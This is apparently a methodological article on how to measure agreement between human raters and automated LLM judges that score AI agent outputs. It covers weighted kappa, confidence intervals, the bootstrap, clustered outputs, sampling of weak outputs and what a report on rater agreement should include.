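Taken literally, the judge's implied reliability means that it made no errors in 2,088 ratings. On three of the dimensions the figure is above 1, which is impossible, although sampling error could explain such a small excess. More plausibly, the judge shares habits with B. If both score a warm tone as real understanding, for example, they will overrate the same dialogues, and their kappa will rise even though both are wrong. The judge gave the same score as B in 90.3% of ratings and the same score as A in 78.7%, while the two people matched in 74.2%. If the judge's kappa with B had been 0.770, the same as with A, its implied reliability would have been 0.88.

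The average scores also show that A and the judge differ by more than random error. The judge averaged 0.17 points lower than A on TheraMind's dialogues and 0.01 points higher on PsychAgent's. Random errors would almost cancel out over the nearly 700 ratings behind each average, so A and the judge probably applied different standards to TheraMind's dialogues. The judge put PsychAgent 0.73 points ahead of TheraMind, B put it 0.72 ahead, and A only 0.55. All three ranked the counsellors in the same order, but we can't tell from the scores whether A was too generous to TheraMind or the judge and B were too harsh.

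Scores for "Perception", which covers how well the counsellor understands the client's feelings, bunched near the top even though the rubric made 3 the default and reserved 5 for dialogues with several clear strengths. This bunching also made the two people's kappa easier for the judge to exceed. The judge's kappa with A on "Perception" was 0.660, which was comfortably above the people's kappa on "Perception" but below their kappa on "Intervention".

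*PsychAgent* recommends the judge as a complement to ratings by several people, and not as a replacement for them.

### Judges that roughly matched people

In *EverydayBench*, the judge's linear kappa with the two people averaged 0.628, and the people's kappa with each other was 0.642. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with the people about as well as they agree with each other. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, had kappas of 0.625 and 0.696 with the two people, but their kappa with each other in that comparison was only 0.570. The second judge therefore looks much better relative to the people, although its average kappa with them was only about 0.03 higher than the first judge's. With 72 scored parts, chance could account for differences of this size.

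The people also scored with the same evidence as the judge, including the judge's findings on whether the web pages cited by the agent supported its claims, so a wrong finding could mislead both. Huang and colleagues tested this earlier checking step separately on 90 claims. The judge agreed with people less (kappa 0.709) than people agreed with each other (0.810).

*IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies how voice agents recover when a caller interrupts them. People and two automated judges chose the better of two replies, or decided whether a reply met a criterion. Each decision has only two options, so kappa is unweighted.

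| Kappa | Better of two replies | Reply meets the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Main judge and people | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Second judge and people | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| The two judges | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Both judges agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. Salimi and colleagues explain that a judge is one fixed rater, while each of their two studies divided the work among about 30 people, who differ from one another. The judges were still well below the real limit, which is the agreement an errorless judge would have reached. By the square-root rule, that is about 0.66 on the first task and 0.63 on the second.

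The judges also agreed with each other much more than they would have if the quality of the replies were all they had in common. In that case, rearranging the calculation used for *PsychAgent* predicts a kappa between them of 0.51 × 0.45 / 0.43 = 0.53 on the first task and 0.45 on the second, but the actual values were 0.75 and 0.70. The comparison between judges covered more voice agents, which may explain part of the gap, but the judges probably also share some habits that people lack. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found a similar pattern on subjective questions about culture. Judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% as high.

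### Averages make a judge look better

An automated judge will usually agree better with the average of several people's scores than with one person's, because averaging removes some of their random error. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, switching from single raters to the average of three raised one correlation from 0.418 to 0.519. Comparing the higher figure with the agreement between two people would overstate how well the judge does relative to a person.

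In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models' grammar and translation in many languages, the average score from three automated judges had a correlation of 0.78 with the average from three people, while pairs of people had a correlation of about 0.71. The paper therefore calls the judges' average a reliable stand-in for human consensus. But the correlations within each group imply reliabilities of about 0.94 for the judges' average and 0.88 for the people's. If both groups had been measuring the same quality, their averages should have had a correlation of about √(0.94 × 0.88) = 0.91. The lower observed correlation suggests that the judges and the people scored somewhat different qualities.

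A fair comparison leaves one person out, averages the others, and measures how well both that person and the judge agree with the average.

### When more than one score is defensible

All these calculations assume that each output has one true score. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine cases where a single rater would accept more than one score as correct. For example, a rater may think a report deserves either a 3 or a 4, but the form accepts only one score. They call this rating indeterminacy and attribute it to missing context or a vague definition of what the rater should judge. It differs from the psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers, in which each had a firm standard.

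Suppose two people and an automated judge give the same scores to 60 of 100 outputs, and either a 3 or a 4 would be reasonable for each of the other 40. If each person chooses between the two scores at random, they match on about half of the 40, so their exact agreement is about 80%. If the judge gives all 40 a 4, its exact agreement with each person is also about 80%. But if an output needs a 4 to pass, the judge passes all 40 while each person passes about 20, so its pass rate is about 20 percentage points higher.

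Indeterminacy can also make a judge look as if it favours one rater. If A always gives the 40 outputs a 3, while B and the judge always give them a 4, the judge agrees with B on every output and with A on only 60, although all three would accept either score for those 40.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The usual way to choose a judge is by its agreement with people's single scores. The researchers compared this with a method that uses all the scores a rater considers reasonable. The usual method sometimes chose a judge that performed as much as 30% worse. On one task, rating whether comments were toxic, it ranked the best judge second from last. The raters in these datasets had given only single answers, so the researchers had to assume how often raters would also have accepted another. The results therefore indicate how large the problem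 can be without measuring how common it is.

The simplest remedy is a rubric rule for cases where two scores seem equally right, such as giving the lower one. A team can also let people and the judge mark every score they would accept. This takes raters more effort, but in the experiments, collecting both a single score and all acceptable scores for a sample of 100 items was enough to correct most of the problem in the rest.

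### The grading scale that brings people and judges closest

The choice of scale can also change how well a judge agrees with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models scored 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions on all three. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the students' average and the models' average, for all items and for the two sets of open-ended writing.

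| Scale | All 150 items | Text summaries | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale was best overall and on four of the six sets of items, and 0–10 was worst overall. But 0–10 was best for chatbot answers, and with 25 items in each set, chance could easily change the order. The study is a reasonable argument for keeping a short scale, though not for replacing a rubric that already works.

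The task mattered far more than the scale. Agreement was about 0.9 for judging how similar two sentences are, but between 0.46 and 0.58 for the open-ended writing, which is closer to what agents produce. On the 0–5 scale, the average of all 12 students' scores had a reliability of 0.93 for the summaries and 0.90 for the chatbot answers, so disagreement among the students can't explain the low agreement. The models' average was much less reliable, at 0.57 and 0.63. The high figure for all 150 items comes partly from mixing very different tasks, which increases the spread of the scores.

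### What a matching judge has shown

If a judge agrees with a person as closely as two people agree with each other, it can replace one of them on similar outputs and with similar raters without lowering agreement much. If its errors are random, it is about as accurate as one person. That accuracy may be enough to rank agents by their average scores. In *IHBench*, people and the main judge often disagreed about individual replies, but their rankings of five voice agents were identical on one task and differed only in the order of two adjacent agents on the other.

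The match applies only to the measure and the people the team compared. In *Trace2Eval*, the judge beat people on within-one agreement but did much worse on kappa. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts but between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average was reliable, so noise did not explain the low correlations, and the experts predicted that average no better than the judge did.

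An automated judge can agree with human raters as closely as they agree with each other and still make systematic errors. Two people's different biases partly offset each other, but a single judge applies the same biases to every output. If it gives higher scores to one agent's style, scoring more outputs will not remove that agent's advantage.

Agreement also can't reveal a fault that the people and the judge both miss, like the incomplete export in the expense tracker. A team can test for this by planting faults. Huang and colleagues altered 472 claims or citations in agents' work, for example by changing a price or swapping the cited page for another. The judge caught 90.7% of the changes. It also changed its verdict on 14 of 120 unaltered claims.

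## How many outputs need two raters, and what should be reported?

A kappa from 72 or 100 double-scored outputs estimates the kappa the same two raters would get on all the outputs they could have scored, which is usually what the team wants to know. Another sample would have given a different estimate, and a 95% interval shows the size of this uncertainty. If the team repeated the sampling and scoring many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the kappa for all the outputs.

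### How far off one kappa can be

Quadratic kappa is close to Pearson's correlation when two raters use the scale alike, so a standard approximation for correlations gives a rough interval. It assumes that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution. The first step converts kappa, k, to a scale on which the size of the error hardly depends on k:

z = ½ × ln((1 + k) / (1 − k))

On this scale (Fisher's z), the standard error for n outputs is 1/√(n − 3). The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of z, and the last step is to convert its ends back to kappa. For a kappa of 0.70 from 100 outputs, z is 0.867 and the interval runs from 0.668 to 1.066, which converts back to a kappa of 0.58 to 0.79.

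| Outputs scored by both raters | 95% interval around a kappa of 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

With 30 outputs, the confidence interval for kappa runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. Halving its width takes about four times as many outputs.

The approximation can fail badly when nearly all the scores are the same. For the thousand essays discussed earlier, it gives an interval of 0.44 to 0.54, but changing a single score moved kappa from 0.49 to 0.61.

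### Choosing a number

The number of outputs a team needs depends on the decision it has to make. Suppose it requires a kappa above 0.70 and wants an 80% chance of showing this with a test at the 5% level. By the same approximation, it needs about 120 outputs if the long-run kappa is 0.80, and about 560 if it is 0.75.

Pass-or-fail verdicts contain less information than scores from 1 to 5, so they require larger samples. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives an example with a two-point scale, in which researchers who expect a kappa of 0.70 and want to rule out 0.60 need 503 patients. For quadratic kappa on a longer scale, the approximation gives about 260.

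Much smaller numbers also appear in the literature, but they are for testing only whether raters agree better than chance. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, simulated raters who scored at random and found that the usual significance test works well with about 2 × k² cases, where k is the number of possible scores. That is 50 cases for a five-point scale, compared with the 200 advised earlier. A kappa of 0.40 from 50 outputs would pass this test.

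Adding raters is an inefficient way to gain precision. In *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024) planned a study of how clinicians classify recordings of babies' heart rates during birth. To show that quadratic kappa exceeds 0.70 if its true value is 0.80, they chose seven observers and 70 recordings, which requires 490 ratings. Two raters scoring 120 items would produce only 240 ratings. The extra observers are worth having if the team wants to know how well people in general agree, because two raters may be an unusually similar pair.

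For a general check of a rubric, 100 outputs, each from a different task, is a reasonable starting point. A team whose kappa is close to the minimum it will accept will need several hundred outputs.

### From the standard error to the bootstrap

A confidence interval can also be calculated from the agreement table, without assuming bell-shaped scores. Cohen's 1960 and 1968 papers gave incorrect formulas for kappa's standard error. Fleiss and colleagues traced the mistake to two contradictory assumptions, that each rater's totals were fixed and that the cell counts varied freely. Their corrected formula treats only the number of items as fixed. The old formulas usually overstated the standard error. For Cohen's example of weighted kappa, the old formula gives 0.090 and the corrected one gives 0.076.

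For the first set, the corrected formula gives a standard error of 0.031 and an interval of 0.76 to 0.89. Calculating the interval on Fisher's scale gives 0.75 to 0.88, which is preferable because kappa cannot exceed 1, so its errors tend to be larger on the low side. For the second set, the interval is 0.11 to 0.48. The two intervals are far apart, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference between the sets.

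Vanbelle and colleagues warn that the standard error Stata prints is valid only for testing whether kappa is 0. For the first set, that standard error would be 0.10, more than three times the correct value for a confidence interval. The resulting interval would run from 0.63 to 1.02, even though kappa cannot exceed 1.

Vanbelle and colleagues' intervals on Fisher's scale are too narrow, because the formula in their supplement divides the standard error by √(1 − k²) instead of 1 − k². For three experts who classified 33 heart-rate recordings, quadratic kappa was 0.70 with a published interval of 0.60 to 0.77. The correct divisor gives about 0.56 to 0.80.

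The bootstrap avoids such formulas by drawing new samples from the scores the team already has. For the first set, it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 outputs at random from the original 100, returning each one before the next draw. Some outputs will appear twice or more, and about 37 will not appear at all.
2. Keep both raters' scores for each drawn output together, and calculate kappa.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
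4. Sort the kappas and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

*EditPropBench* (2026), which tests whether language models carry a changed fact through a whole scientific manuscript, used 10,000 such resamples. Kappa between two people judging whether a passage had been changed was 0.90, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.00 from 52 items.

Kappa for whether the passage should have changed was −0.04, with an interval of only −0.09 to 0.00. This narrow interval does not mean the study measured agreement precisely. Almost all the answers were probably the same, and the raters never gave the rare answer to the same item. Resampling can't produce a pair of scores that is missing from the data, so no resample could show agreement on the rare answer.

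### Several outputs from one task

Both the formula and the simple bootstrap assume that each output provides separate evidence, but outputs from the same task often don't. If the instructions are ambiguous, for example, the raters may disagree about every agent's attempt for the same reason. In that case, four attempts at each of 25 tasks provide less information than one attempt at each of 100 tasks.

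Kappa itself is calculated in the usual way, as *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* notes for several findings from one patient, but its standard error changes. A rough guide is the design effect, the factor by which the variance of an estimate grows:

design effect = 1 + similarity × (outputs per task − 1)

Similarity runs from 0, when outputs from one task are no more alike than outputs from different tasks, to 1, when they are interchangeable. If the first set came from 25 tasks with four outputs each and a similarity of 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5. The 100 outputs would give about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval would widen from 0.75–0.88 to about 0.69–0.90.

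The remedy is to resample whole tasks. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* (Vanbelle, 2017) describes the procedure for patients who each contribute several images. For agent outputs, the team draws tasks with replacement until it has as many as in the original sample, and includes every output from each drawn task.

The effect of allowing for related items varies. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, compared 1,200 pairs of proposals from 200 research contexts. Resampling contexts instead of pairs widened the intervals for the models' ability by 11% to 27% but did not change the models' ranking. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), standard errors that allowed for related questions were up to three times as large as those that did not.

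With few tasks, even the corrected interval may be too narrow. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as a usual minimum for related methods. Vanbelle's simulations, however, gave acceptable results in most cases with 20 groups of two to four items. The test became less reliable when kappa was high.

Several scores for one output create the same problem. A team that scores 100 outputs on five dimensions has 500 pairs of scores, but the five pairs for each output may not be independent, because a rater who misses a serious fault may score several dimensions too high. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) resampled individual criteria and acknowledges that this ignores the dependence among criteria for the same answer.

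It can be hard to decide which group to resample when estimating an interval for kappa. In *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management* (Çögenli, 2026), two raters scored 240 outputs from 60 conversations with five AI assistants on a scale of 1 to 3. Exact agreement was 63.7%, within-one agreement was 99.6% and quadratic kappa was 0.37. Resampling whole conversations gave an interval for kappa of 0.27 to 0.48.

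But the raters' disagreements depended on the assistant. In the overall verdicts derived from the scores, the raters disagreed about all 12 conversations with Gemini and all 12 with Le Chat, but about none of the 36 with the other three assistants. The 60 conversations were therefore far from independent, and they came from only four scenarios, so the interval is probably too narrow as a guide to agreement on other assistants or scenarios.

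### The raters are a sample too

Resampling outputs or tasks shows how agreement might change if the same people scored different work. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) states that its intervals reflect the choice of questions, given the physicians who took part. Other physicians might agree more or less.

With enough raters, a team can resample both raters and outputs. *QICOM* (2026), a program for evaluating medical images, does this for comparisons in which every reader sees every case. It was tested on simulated judgments of the difference between two images, with standard deviations of 0.35 between readers, 0.50 between cases and 0.40 for the remaining error. With four readers and 12 cases, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.23. A thousand cases would reduce it only to 0.18, because adding cases doesn't reduce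 the error that comes from having only four readers.

Two raters are too few to resample, so a team with only two should state that its confidence interval applies only to those two. If the team plans to hire new raters, it should also have another pair score a batch of outputs.

### Seven items

A very small sample can establish little about agreement. In *Beyond Training*, the study of AI governance in which two people rated seven mechanisms, unweighted kappa was 0.53, as given earlier, linear kappa was 0.63 and quadratic kappa was 0.74. If the raters had agreed on one more mechanism, quadratic kappa would have been 0.87.

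Only one set of scores fits the published figures. Both raters gave a 1 to the same three mechanisms, a 2 to one and a 3 to another. The author gave the other two a 1, and the second rater gave them a 2. Without the mechanism that both scored 3, kappa would be 0.33.

We can work out the bootstrap for these seven pairs exactly. About 9% of resamples omit both the mechanism both raters scored 2 and the one both scored 3. In nearly all of these, the author's scores are all 1 while the second rater's vary, so kappa is 0. Another 9% omit both mechanisms the raters disagreed on, so kappa is 1. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0 to 1.

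The author handled the small sample carefully by sealing the first set of ratings before seeing the second, choosing quadratic weights in advance, and publishing the kappas for the other weights. *Beyond Training* calls the raw counts of matches and differences the more transparent summary, and they are the better basis for judgement when there are only seven items.

### Pooling dimensions

When a rubric has several dimensions, pooling all the scores to calculate a single kappa can make agreement look much better than it is on any one dimension.

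Suppose the two raters in the second set also score the same outputs for originality, and each gives every output an originality score exactly two points below its quality score. Kappa is 0.31 on each dimension. When the scores for both dimensions are combined in one list, the mean squared difference between the raters is still 0.53, but the scores now range from 1 to 5. The mean squared difference expected by chance therefore rises from 0.76 to 2.76, and kappa rises to 0.81. This increase reflects the raters' agreement that the outputs are less original than they are good, and the raters are no better at telling outputs apart.

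Granqvist and colleagues explain in this way why their pooled kappa exceeded the average of the separate ones, and they recommend interpreting agreement dimension by dimension. If a team needs one overall figure, it can average the separate kappas, as the study of German clinical questions did for its five answers per question. The team should still report the separate values beside the average.

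### A random sample or extra weak outputs

Good agents produce few weak outputs. If 10% of an agent's outputs are weak, a random sample of 100 will contain only about ten, which is too few to show whether the raters recognise them. A team may therefore double-score extra weak outputs, but adding them raises kappa, as adding empty files to the second set did.

The table assumes that the strong outputs have scores like those in the second set, and that the weak ones have the same pattern two points lower. The raters' errors are the same size throughout.

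| Share of weak outputs | Mean squared difference expected by chance | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 1.48 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 2.76 | 0.81 |

If 10% of the agent's work is weak, 0.64 describes the raters' agreement on its normal output, and 0.81 describes their agreement on an artificial mixture. The team can correct for the mixture if it knows each output's chance of selection. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018) explains how to do this for weighted kappa, in a study of Italian research assessments.

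Suppose an automated judge sorts 1,000 outputs into 100 weak ones and 900 others, and the team draws 50 from each group at random. Each sampled weak output represents 2 outputs, and each of the other sampled outputs represents 18. The team multiplies the counts from the two groups by 2 and 18, adds them into one agreement table, and calculates kappa from that table. In the example, this brings kappa back from 0.81 to 0.64.

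Because the correction counts some outputs nine times as much as others, the 100 outputs estimate an overall average only about as precisely as 61 chosen at random would. The bootstrap should resample each group separately and apply the same weights.

A random sample is the better default for a single overall figure. Adding more weak outputs is worthwhile when missing a bad one would have serious consequences, if the team reports results for each group separately.

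### What to report

The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies, published in 2011, are a 15-item checklist for studies of this kind. Gerke and colleagues found them very helpful for both planning a study and writing it up. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* stresses the need to describe how the test cases were chosen, since picking only high-quality cases, for example, can bias the result.

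For two raters who score agent outputs, a report needs the following.

| Item | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Agreement table for each dimension | Recalculate any coefficient and see which scores the raters confuse |
| Scale and weights | Compare the kappa with others of the same kind |
| Numbers of outputs and tasks, and how the team chose them | Judge how far the result applies to other outputs |
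| Kappa for each dimension, with an interval and its method | See how much another sample might change it |
| Exact and within-one agreement, each with its chance level | Separate real agreement from what the mix of scores would produce anyway |
| Each rater's mean score | Spot a severity difference |
| What the raters could not see | Judge whether expectations or the other rater's scores could have influenced them |
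| How the team settled differences | Check that agreement was calculated first, and know where the final scores came from |

Çögenli specifies that the second rater was blind to the first rater's scores, notes and verdicts, but that the outputs themselves were not blinded. The article also explains that the first rater alone reconsidered the disputed scores, so readers know that the final verdicts rest heavily on one person's judgement.

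Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of scores, along with at least one chance-corrected coefficient and one figure that directly shows the size of the disagreement. They advise against verbal labels, partly because labels ignore the interval. For example, a kappa of 0.71 counts as "substantial" whether the lower end of its interval is 0.69 or 0.49.

If each output in the first set came from a different task, the report could read:

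> Two raters each scored the same 100 agent outputs for overall quality on a scale from 1 to 5. We drew the outputs at random, one per task. Neither rater knew which system had produced an output or what score the other had given. Quadratic weighted kappa, which we chose before scoring began, was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.88, from the large-sample standard error on Fisher's scale). The raters gave the same score to 56% of outputs (22% expected by chance) and scores within one point of each other to 97% (59% expected by chance). Their mean scores were 3.11 and 3.14. We calculated these figures before any discussion. A third person then set the final score for the 44 outputs on which the raters differed. The appendix contains the full agreement table.

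### Three or more raters, or missing scores

Cohen's kappa, weighted or not, compares two raters. If the same three or more people score every output, the simplest approach is to calculate quadratic kappa for each pair and average the results. *CATEKAPPA* (2026), an application for planning and analysing such studies, describes the unweighted version, called Light's kappa, and notes that it does not assume all raters use the categories equally often. The kappa for each pair is worth reporting too, because one unusual rater lowers the value for every pair that includes them.

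An intraclass correlation is the natural choice when the team will use the raters' average, because it can give the reliability of that average as well as of one person's score. A report should name which of the two main versions it uses, because the agreement version counts it as error when one rater is harsher than the other, and the consistency version ignores this difference. For the pair of raters who were always exactly one point apart, the consistency version gives 1, although quadratic kappa was 0.71.

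Fleiss' kappa also handles several raters, but in its usual form it counts a one-point disagreement as much as a larger one. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that it does not measure reliability on an ordinal scale. Fleiss' kappa suits pass-or-fail verdicts and unordered categories.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most convenient choice when some scores are missing, or when different people score different outputs. With squared distances, it is

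alpha = 1 − (mean squared difference within outputs / mean squared difference between any two scores)

The numerator measures differences between scores for the same output, and the denominator measures differences among all the scores, whoever gave them. The calculation excludes outputs with only one score. For the first set, alpha is 0.83, the same as quadratic kappa.

*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* compared alpha with Fleiss' kappa on 50 breast cancer cases that four readers had graded blind. For one four-level score, Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, while alpha was 0.70 when it accounted for the order of the levels. When both coefficients treated the levels as unordered, they were nearly identical except on the one measure with missing values, where Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 and alpha was 0.69.

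The usual formula also gave narrower intervals for Fleiss' kappa than the bootstrap did. For the intensity of one stain, the formula gave 0.54 to 0.71 and the bootstrap gave 0.42 to 0.78. The bootstrap is the safer choice for a sample of that size.

No coefficient can correct for scores that are missing for a reason. For example, if raters skip the outputs they find hardest, the remaining scores will agree better than a complete set would. A report should include the number of missing scores and, if the raters know, why they are missing.
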